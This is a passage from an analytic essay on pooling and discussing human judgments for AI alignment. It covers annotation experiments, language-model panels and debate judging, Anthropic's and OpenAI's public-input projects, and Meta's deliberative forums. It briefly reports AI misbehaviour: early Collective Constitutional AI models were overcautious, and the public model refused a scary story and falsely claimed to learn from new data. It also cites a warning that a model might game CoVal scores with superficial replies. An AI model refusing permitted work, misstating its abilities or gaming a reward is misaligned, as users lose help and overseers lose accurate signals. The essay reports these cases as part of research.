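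The annotation studies give good evidence that clearer terms reduce disagreement, but weaker evidence that disagreement about values remains afterward. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, guidelines reduced disagreement about toxicity only half as much as they reduced disagreement about word similarity, and the researchers suggest that toxicity disputes may be harder to resolve. But they did not sort the disputes by cause, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining disputes were about values.

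Discussion can also narrow differences on moral questions, as in the Haifa experiment, but group members there still differed afterwards, and some of the convergence may have been conformity. It therefore seems safest to let raters report that they still disagree, as workers in *Cicero* could when they ended a chat. A developer could then correct labels based on a misunderstanding and keep a soft label for the rest.

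### What a discussed label costs

The studies report what they paid raters, which allows rough comparisons. The table leaves out training, bonuses and the researchers' own time.

| Task | Work | Approximate pay |
|---|---|---|
| Did this person live there? | One worker's answer, alone | $0.05 |
| Did this person live there? | One worker's answer with a justification and a discussion | $0.60 |
| How toxic is this comment? | One rating, alone | $0.50 |
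| Word pairs and comments | Discussions to produce guidelines, per item discussed | $8 |
| Qualities of a news comment | Six labels by a rater who attends weekly meetings | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| French citizens' comments | One comment marked up by one student | €1 |

Workers in the residence task received $0.50 per discussion and had about one discussion per question, so a discussed answer cost about 12 times as much as a plain one. A discussion took 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a written argument and reconsidering. Workers spent much of that time waiting for the other person to reply, and Chen and colleagues expected discussions to cost much less if workers could reply whenever it suited them.

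These chats were still far quicker than a formal meeting. If two raters spent 225 seconds on each of the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, they would need about 1,300 hours between them, compared with about 21,000 hours for nominal group meetings. Skipping the items on which they already agreed would cut the 1,300 hours by about half.

Whether discussion is worth the money depends on how hard the question is. Pradhan and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Ryan Drapeau and colleagues, in which asking workers to justify their answers generally made them more accurate, but spending the same budget on more answers without justifications improved accuracy more. Chen and colleagues reply that extra answers stop helping on the hardest questions. They report that the accuracy of combined independent answers had levelled off at about 65% on questions like theirs.

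Both could be right, depending on how hard the question is. Suppose a worker alone has a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly and a 40% chance on a hard one, and discussion raises each by 16.7 percentage points. For slightly less than the price of one discussed answer, a developer can buy 11 answers given without discussion and take a majority vote. If the workers make independent errors, the vote is right 92% of the time on the ordinary question, compared with 87% for the discussed answer, but only 25% of the time on the hard question, compared with 57%.

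Chen and colleagues conclude that a developer who only needs to label training data may do better to skip discussion and buy more labels, even noisy ones. They would save discussion for difficult test sets and for high-stakes decisions that need an explanation. Discussion costs less per label when it produces guidelines that raters can reuse. Chen and Zhang's discussions cost about $800 and produced 11 rules. If raters used those rules to produce 100,000 labels, the discussions would add less than one cent to the cost of each.

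### Language models that discuss

Developers can also have several language models discuss replies before rating them. In September 2026, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reported on groups of three small models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers followed the procedure they had used with people, collecting private answers before and after a discussion. The models exchanged chat messages of about seven words each until all three declared the same answer.

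In one task, the models looked at photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. The average of a group's three private estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, compared with about 2.5 for the estimate the group agreed on after discussion. Discussion was therefore more accurate than averaging, though the models remained poor at the task. Showing the models one another's estimates without letting them talk also reduced their errors, but by less.

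In another, they rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half for a talk and rejected the rest. The ratings each group agreed on matched the conference's decisions better than the average of its members' first ratings did.

Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking on either task, whichever of the three models was used. This fits the earlier concern about simulated Delphi panels that use a single model. The best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups' agreed answers on both tasks, but it was Gemini, estimating privately, on the jar task and Claude on the paper ratings. Nobody could have known in advance which model would do best. With a value question, a developer could not find out afterwards either, and choosing one model would mean choosing whose outlook to train on.

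The models also agreed easily, though they were told to try to reach consensus. All 600 groups that discussed papers reached a joint rating, as did 167 of the 168 groups that discussed jars. On 82 of the 100 papers, the models' private ratings afterwards matched the agreed ones exactly. If they behaved the same way over the letter, almost every soft label would be 0% or 100%, and a developer would have to look at the models' first answers to find any disagreement.

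### Judging a debate, then discussing it

A paper from October 2026 found less benefit from discussion, both for people and for copies of one model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and judges decided which statement was true. The experiments had 507 human participants. Weaker language models also acted as judges, and their prompts gave them either a true or a false belief about the general topic.

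Reading a debate made people more accurate. Among those who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The table gives their accuracy before and after the discussion.

| Judges, after reading the debate | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
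| People in groups of two to four | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of one model, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The people gained nothing from talking. Everyone in a group had just read the same arguments, so they had little private evidence to share. The workers in *Cicero*, by contrast, talked with someone who had reached the opposite answer through different reasoning, and often one of the two had missed a rule.

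Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the most accurate human decisions. Majority votes taken after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. People who discussed were about as accurate, and most of the improvement came from the debate that everyone had read before voting. Voting is still cheaper than discussion. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments. Asking raters how sure they are might therefore give a developer some of what discussion is meant to provide, at almost no extra cost.

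Among the language models, requiring consensus reduced accuracy. In panels of three copies of a model, judges who were outnumbered after the debate switched sides in 25.1% of cases when they were free to disagree and 53.8% when the panel had to reach consensus. Majority judges switched in 8.2% and 5.1% of cases, respectively. When free to disagree, outnumbered judges were also more likely to give up a correct answer (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). The loss of accuracy under forced consensus came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief.

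In the mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% versus 11.1%). Variety among the models may explain this, but Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic backgrounds in their prompts, so the two effects are hard to separate. All the panels were also artificial because the researchers decided in advance which judges would start with a false belief.

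Two studies, one by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues and one by Carro and colleagues, found that discussion helps a group of different models more than it helps copies of one model. Federico Barrera-Lemarchand worked on both. The researchers scored the models against correct answers or decisions people had already made. Reviewing papers comes closest to a value judgment, because reviewers have to decide what makes research good, but a high score on that task means only that the models agreed with the conference. Different models can correct one another's counting mistakes, but when they disagree about the letter, neither study gives a reason to think their joint verdict is better than their separate ones.

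### Would a reward model trained on discussed labels be better?

None of these experiments compared a reward model trained on discussed labels with one trained on independent labels, so they don't show whether Chen and colleagues' advice to buy more noisy labels holds for reward models. As with averaging, the advice is plausible where raters' errors are scattered, but less so where most raters misread a term in the same way.

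A developer could compare discussed and independent labels by spending the same amount on each for the same prompts, then training a reward model on each kind. Choosing labels to test the two models would be difficult, because labels from people who had discussed the replies would tend to favour the model trained on discussed labels, and independent labels would tend to favour the other. The developer could report both results and add questions with checkable answers, such as whether the chat mentions the mother's dementia. It would also help to record how each model scores replies that a minority of raters had rejected before the discussion.

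## Public-input projects that pooled votes and ratings

Discussion is more practical for general principles than for single labels. But when Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about 1,000 members of the public on how a chatbot should behave, participants could write down their views but not talk to one another.

### Recruiting a public and collecting its statements

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes their joint experiment, from recruitment to a trained model. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The sample was not matched on race because the company's tools did not allow it.

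Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted nonsense or off-topic statements. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter probably also excluded many people who had heard of ChatGPT but had not recently discussed it.

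Participants used Polis, the online voting tool, to agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive." After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do so, though that reason would be weaker for a chatbot that can send emails.

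The average participant voted on about 34 statements, roughly an eighth of the 275, so hardly anyone can have seen most of the list.

Staff had written 21 of the statements to show participants what a useful one looked like. Huang and colleagues think these "seed statements" made little difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them. Their appendices give some reason to doubt this, since at least nine of the 21 appear almost word for word in the finished constitution. Five of those nine came from the constitution Anthropic already used. The public did vote for them, and might have proposed similar ones unprompted. The researchers report that the two constitutions share about half their concepts, but some of that overlap started with Anthropic's staff.

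### A score that requires support from every group

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers wanted support from people who otherwise disagreed. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into opinion groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. Each statement's group-aware consensus score is the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

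GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2) × …

The table applies this formula to two groups of equal size.

| Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Average support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 0.41 |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

A statement with 65% support in both groups scores higher than one with 90% support in one group and 45% in the other, even though the second has the higher average. The score gives both groups equal weight regardless of size, and a statement that nobody in one group supports scores zero, however popular it is in the other.

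This protects only minorities that the algorithm identifies as a group. If 5% of the members of each group find a statement deeply offensive and everyone else agrees with it, it scores 0.90. The votes also don't record how strongly anyone feels. More groups lower the score, so 86% support in each of five groups would give only 0.47.

Huang and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing constitution contained that many, and they knew their training method worked with a document of that size. The level of public agreement a principle needed therefore depended on the length of the constitution that Anthropic's employees had written.

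Most statements were not very divisive. The researchers measured polarization as 1 minus the difference between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passes. They take this as a sign of common ground on how chatbots should behave.

This may be partly because vague statements are easy to agree with. Under the finished constitution, the model should choose the response that is "most worthwhile" and the one that "has the most good qualities". Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and the constitution leaves out both that statement and its opposite. Anyone applying the constitution to the family-house letter would find principles in favour of being as helpful as possible to the user, respecting human autonomy, and avoiding responses that people could use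 for scams. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

### Turning statements into principles

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses principles written as instructions for comparing two replies, so staff changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also merged similar statements and ended up with 75 principles, compared with 58 in the existing constitution.

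Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, says the team argued about whether to merge duplicate statements. Keeping them would have preserved more information about what most people wanted. But many people may have submitted the same idea only because Polis had not shown them anyone else's version, and the repetition would give that idea more influence in training. Anthropic says it is not sure it made the right choice, and its own constitution is also repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times.

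### Training and testing two models

For each prompt in a database, a language model judges which of two replies better fits a principle. These judgments then train a reward model. Anthropic trained one chatbot on the public constitution and another on its existing standard constitution, and kept everything else the same.

Early versions of both models were so cautious that they might answer "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful remarks. Staff fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. They also used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic later said was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had few relevant prompts. For example, a principle about disability would have little effect if few prompts were relevant to it.

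| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo is a rating calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. A gap of 22 points is small, and means that the standard model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the gap as barely significant, while Anthropic's earlier blog post reported no significant difference. Their paper also calls the measure harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another.

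The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it doesn't have enough information to answer a question. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, race and gender. The researchers suggest that the public's principle about accessibility helps explain the large improvement on disability. The public's principles on impartiality may explain some of the other improvements, but the experiment changed the whole constitution at once, so it can't separate the effects of individual principles.

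In another test, the researchers compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans from across the political spectrum. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The result shows that resembling the public's opinions is a different goal from following its instructions. It doesn't show that training failed, since people may well want a chatbot that does not repeat their politics back to them.

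None of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution.

### A vote described as deliberation

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo, calls the project an "online deliberative process". Participants could get ideas from one another's statements, but they could not ask what a statement meant, object to it or give a reason for their vote. In effect the project pooled votes on statements that the voters had partly written. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation between participants in future, to produce "a more reflective public voice". Only the researchers exchanged reasons. Three of them merged the statements separately, then settled their differences by consensus.

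One principle in the public constitution is "Choose the response that is least scary." When a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the standard model wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may have meant that AI itself should not frighten people. In a conversation, someone could have asked whether the principle also covered scary stories.

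Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter as it received more data. The standard model correctly answered that its knowledge did not change with new experiences. The public constitution also has several principles about truthfulness, and a participant who saw them alongside the one about learning might have noticed that the latter could encourage false claims.

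The public model did better in at least one case, where it explained why the moon landings were real while the standard model responded that it had no view.

### Rankings with reasons

OpenAI asked people about specific replies, whereas Anthropic asked about abstract principles. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports OpenAI's study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. OpenAI had generated three of the four replies to reflect different opinions about how a chatbot should answer.

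To compare the participants' views with its Model Spec, which they did not read, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences. It might have agreed with the participants nearly as often without seeing the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the replies without it.

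OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the rankings and reasons, suggested new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the automated ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed that in one conversation people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

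OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Some of the adopted changes only clarified wording that participants already agreed with in substance. OpenAI was less willing to change rules with more authority in the Spec, particularly those that users and businesses cannot override.

The reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. A chatbot could write millions of political messages, each tailored to one voter, but someone who reads only one may see nothing wrong with it. OpenAI also mentions erotica, which participants judged without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

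These are sensible reasons for caution, and discussion can supply this kind of information. OpenAI could have described the risks to participants and asked them to rank the replies again. If their preferences had changed, the company would have had public support for its decision. If not, it would have known that it was overruling people who had heard its reasons. OpenAI didn't do this, and it didn't ask participants about the final proposals either.

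### Criteria that only their authors rated

In the same study, participants also rated criteria for judging each reply, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset. After ranking the four replies, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the reply should definitely avoid this) to 10 (it should definitely do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

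After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. If everyone saw the same six ready-made criteria for a given prompt, most of the other criteria each had a rating from only one person.

Hitzig and colleagues published the data in two forms. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, even when they conflict. A reply's score depends on which criteria it meets, and each criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give "The letter is accurate" an average rating of 5, for a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. One of them also writes "The reply should respond to the message about dementia" and rates it 10, for a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. That criterion then counts as much as the one all 16 people rated. If the others had missed the message, this might be a good result.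 If they had noticed it and didn't care, it would give one participant far too much influence. The formula can't distinguish these cases because nobody asked the other 15 to rate the criterion.

CoVal-core keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. Language models did much of the rewriting and merging, with human review. In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants favoured both a criterion for a clear moral objection and one for a neutral, non-judgmental tone. CoVal-core includes neither, though it does include criteria for warning about legal penalties and challenging sexist stereotypes. The shorter list is easier to use but no longer shows that people had conflicting wishes about whether to scold him.

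In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. OpenAI calculated that ranking by averaging each reply's position, which amounts to a Borda count.

The full and core versions did about equally well, which Hitzig and colleagues take as evidence that the short lists keep most of the useful information. But averaging the rankings already reduces the influence of unusual views. A criterion that matters greatly to 5% of people would barely improve a prediction of the average, so this test provides little evidence about whether such criteria are worth keeping.

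### What the reasons added

OpenAI's participants gave reasons for their rankings, which made the rankings more useful to the company. If people rank a refusal last, a developer cannot tell from the ranking alone whether they wanted the information or disliked the tone. A written criterion can show which, and outsiders can inspect and dispute it.

However, participants never saw each other's reasons, so those reasons could not help them judge better. A person who had missed the message about dementia would rank the replies without considering it, even if ten others had written about it. People also rated the criteria after ranking the replies, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

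Polis let participants react to one another's statements, but only by voting. OpenAI could combine the two designs by showing each new criterion to later participants before they rank the replies. To find out what the criteria contributed, it could compare these participants with others who saw only how most people had ranked the replies. Rowe and Wright made a similar comparison with forecasters.

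### Moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a design between voting and conversation. Each participant chats with a language model about how a chatbot should answer a difficult prompt. The model asks follow-up questions to find out what the participant thinks matters in such a situation, then summarises the answers as a short "values card".

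Participants then consider other people's cards in pairs. For each pair, a language model writes a story about someone who moved from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If enough people say yes, the pair becomes an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The arrows form a "moral graph" for that kind of situation, and a developer would train on the values that many arrows lead to.

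For the letter about the house, one card might describe looking for the clearest way to say what the daughter wants. Another might describe looking for signs that the mother understands the request and feels free to refuse. Suppose 24 out of 30 voters say that someone who moved from the first card to the second became wiser. The graph then has an arrow from the first card to the second, toward protecting the mother, although the voters have not spoken to one another.

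Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Of the participants, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although the researchers gave no one extra weight as an expert.

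In this design, participants judge directly whether a change of mind is an improvement, which votes and rankings don't measure. It resembles the test of reflective endorsement, except that participants judge an imaginary person's change instead of their own. Some may also use "wiser" to mean "closer to what I think".

The language model also has considerable influence, since it conducts the interviews and writes the stories. A well-written story could make almost any change look like growth. A researcher could check for this by giving separate groups the same two cards with stories that run in opposite directions. If most people in both groups said the character had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

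### Where staff discretion entered

In all these projects, somebody had to turn many opinions into usable text, and the organisers made many choices before and after the public took part.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's rankings and CoVal | Moral graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Americans who had recently read about and discussed AI | People in 19 countries who could read English | A sample of Americans |
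| What they judged | Statements that had passed moderation, including 21 by staff | Prompts, replies and six criteria per prompt, chosen or generated by OpenAI | Values and stories in a language model's wording |
| How the answers became text | Staff merged and reworded statements | Researchers and language models proposed changes to the Spec and edited the criteria | A language model wrote and merged the cards |
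| Who decided what to use | Staff set the cut-off, the prompts and the weight of the harmlessness data | Internal reviewers accepted or rejected changes to the Spec | Researchers chose how to rank the values in the graph |

A veto is the easiest of these decisions for outsiders to question, because they can compare the proposal with the outcome. They will find it harder to notice what participants never had a chance to consider. For instance, OpenAI's participants could rank four replies to a political question but could not say that the company had left out a more important question.

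Anthropic released the votes and its analysis code, so outsiders can recalculate the constitution with a different cut-off or without the seed statements. OpenAI published its participants' responses. Outsiders cannot repeat the training as easily. Anthropic says its own team might not have managed it without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI.

Neither company asked its participants to approve the finished text. A final vote would have required no discussion and would have caught at least some misreadings, perhaps including the rule against scary responses.

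### Whether released models use the public's input

The model trained on the public constitution was a research experiment, but Anthropic chose one of that constitution's 75 principles for use in a released product. Anthropic said that it added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, from the Collective Constitutional AI research, for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* lists Constitutional AI among the methods used to train those models.

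It is unclear whether that principle still plays a role. The earlier constitution was a list of principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new one, which Fortune (2026) describes as a detailed document about what Claude is, how it should behave and what values it should have. Anthropic calls the new document its "final authority" on Claude's behaviour and says all other training should be consistent with it.

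OpenAI's route from public input to training is less direct. In August 2025 the company said the changes it had adopted would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. OpenAI describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so its later models have probably learned from guidance that the study influenced. But the company has also cautioned that its released models do not fully follow the Spec, and a change in wording may not change a model's behaviour.

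Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to score five GPT-5 models that OpenAI had already trained. They recommend it mainly for diagnosis and controlled experiments, and warn that a model rewarded for its CoVal score might learn to write long replies that address each criterion superficially. OpenAI could test whether the public's changes to the Spec made any difference by training two otherwise identical models, one on the Spec with the changes and one on the Spec without them, as Anthropic did with its two constitutions.

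## Public-input projects in which people deliberated

Meta has consulted the public about AI differently from Anthropic and OpenAI. Participants in its Community Forums read about a question and discuss it in small groups before answering in private. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed this method, called deliberative polling, in 1988. He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs the forums with Meta. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that an ordinary poll records whatever opinions people have ready, while Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think with a better chance to consider the issue.

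### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organiser recruits a sample meant to represent the public and surveys everyone in it.
2. The organiser invites some of these people to the event and keeps others as a control group.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for experts.
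5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of all the participants.
6. Participants privately answer the same survey again, and so does the control group.

A deliberative poll ends in statistical pooling, because the organiser averages the private answers that people give after deliberating. No group has to reach a verdict. The poll resembles the estimate-talk-estimate procedures, with a briefing and experts added. Like the Buenos Aires experiment, it spreads participants over many small groups.

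The control group shows how far opinions would have moved anyway. The organiser subtracts its change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

### Meta's forum on chatbots

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum that Meta held over a weekend in October 2023. The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people were in control groups. Each country's participants deliberated separately on 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users. Participants met in groups by video on a Stanford platform, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and moved the group through the agenda.

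The polling company YouGov recruited everyone from its online panels, which people join voluntarily. It interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom a third were interested in taking part. About 39% of those invited attended. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to that population.

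That conclusion seems too strong. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew Research Center survey that July found that only about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The weights did not correct for an interest in AI or a willingness to spend a weekend discussing it.

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The largest effect in any country was on whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. In the table, the controls' change is the participants' change minus the effect.

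| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Support fell among participants everywhere, but it also fell among the controls, who never attended. The controls' drop was more than a third as large as the participants' in the United States and about half as large in Germany, where the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The controls may have read about AI in the news, or the first survey may have started them thinking about it.

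The largest effect in Germany was a rise of 1.01 points in support for chatbots that take their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. In Spain it was a rise of 0.99 points in support for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete them. The German figure may overstate the effect, because participants there had started 0.70 points below the controls, and such gaps tend to shrink when people answer again, even if nothing has persuaded them.

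Another German result concerned a proposal to let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Participants' support fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04, while the controls' support fell by 0.57 from a higher start. The forum's estimated effect was therefore an increase of 0.45 points, which could mislead readers into thinking participants' support rose if it were reported without the other figures. Deliberation may have kept participants from being affected by whatever lowered the controls' support, or the two groups' scores may simply have moved closer together when measured again.

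Of 144 comparisons (36 ratings in each of four countries), 30 were significant at the 5% level. About seven would be significant by chance if the forum had no effect, so it probably changed some opinions, though most ratings showed no clear effect. Like the analysis of the Japanese lever experiment, the tests treat people who had talked to one another as independent.

Fewer people may have changed sides than the percentages suggest. Among Spanish participants, the share who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, which Chang and colleagues describe as 16% of participants changing their minds. But the share who answered "don't know" fell by 5.7 points, so some of the new supporters may not have had an opinion before.

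Both before and after the forum, large majorities in every country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance. A developer would have more reason to train on that preference after people had heard the arguments against it, although the preference might have lasted because those arguments were weak.

### Later forums on AI agents and regulation

At Meta's next forum, in October 2024, participants deliberated on how AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf, should interact with people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes separate deliberations in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Nearly 900 people took part, and another 1,033 served as a control group.

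In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a joint forum on AI agents with several companies, listed in its *People Shaping AI* as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also liked agents adapting to a user's culture, provided the agents ask about it rather than guess.

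Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives much the same account. Both summaries describe what people preferred but not how much discussion changed their views. Someone who left the forum favouring an agent that asks for approval may have arrived with that view, so the summaries alone are weak evidence about the effects of deliberation.

The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, held in October 2025 for a debate about legislation. Participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law that regulates algorithms used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. A sample of 52 is small for estimating a state's opinion. If half of the participants supported a proposal, the standard error would be about seven percentage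 points, even with perfect random sampling.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has said that more companies will join an industry forum in 2026. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, lists industry and Meta forums only up to 2025.

### When like-minded people deliberate

The main experimental challenge to this kind of project is a 2005 study in Colorado by Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein. They brought together about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Glaeser and Sunstein cite these groups as examples of polarization. The researchers screened participants to make each group like-minded. For instance, they asked people in advance about Vice President Dick Cheney, and sent home those in Boulder who liked him and those in Colorado Springs who didn't.

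Participants privately gave their views on affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and an international treaty on global warming. They then discussed each subject in groups of about six, tried to agree on a position and answered privately again. The researchers reported in 2007 that the Boulder groups had become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed less with one another. Because the final answers were private, politeness toward the group cannot fully explain the shift.

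Fishkin replies that deliberative polls prevent this by mixing people at random, giving them balanced briefings, providing moderators and competing experts, and not asking groups to agree. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* claims that structured discussion between supporters of different parties reduced polarization on many contested issues in three national experiments.

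Random mixing can make one-sided groups rare. If 60% of the public leans one way and 40% the other, about 16% of random groups of four will be entirely on one side, compared with about 0.6% of groups of ten. Mixing doesn't help if the whole pool of raters leans the same way.

The best evidence for Fishkin's reply is an analysis he published with Robert Luskin and others in 2022. They compared each group's views on each issue before and after discussion in 21 deliberative polls, for a total of 2,601 cases. The groups did not routinely polarize, and they showed faint tendencies toward agreement and moderation. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, but the number of cases makes it hard to dismiss the result as a lucky selection.

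Both findings can be true because the designs differ in many ways. The Colorado groups were like-minded, had no balanced briefing or experts, and tried to agree. Comparing them with deliberative polls cannot show which of these features matters most. A researcher could find out by keeping the briefing and moderation of a deliberative poll and randomly assigning some participants to like-minded groups.

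In Meta's forum, the views of people who had used chatbots generally moved closer to the views of people who hadn't, and vice versa, though conformity could explain some of this, as in the Haifa experiment.

### Separating the briefing from the talk

Meta's control groups only answered two surveys, so the measured effect combines the briefing, the expert sessions and the discussion. It may also include what people learned by trying chatbots, because the share of American participants who had ever used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys.

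The forum's knowledge test doesn't separate these influences either. Participants answered five factual questions before and after, and the largest gain in every country was on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". The briefing contained the answers to all five, so people could have improved without speaking to anyone.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points to experiments that test the parts of deliberative polling separately. In one, published in 2010, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues studied a poll near New Haven, Connecticut, about expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and half discussed tax revenue first. The researchers surveyed participants between the two discussions so they could compare those who had already discussed a topic with those who had only prepared for it.

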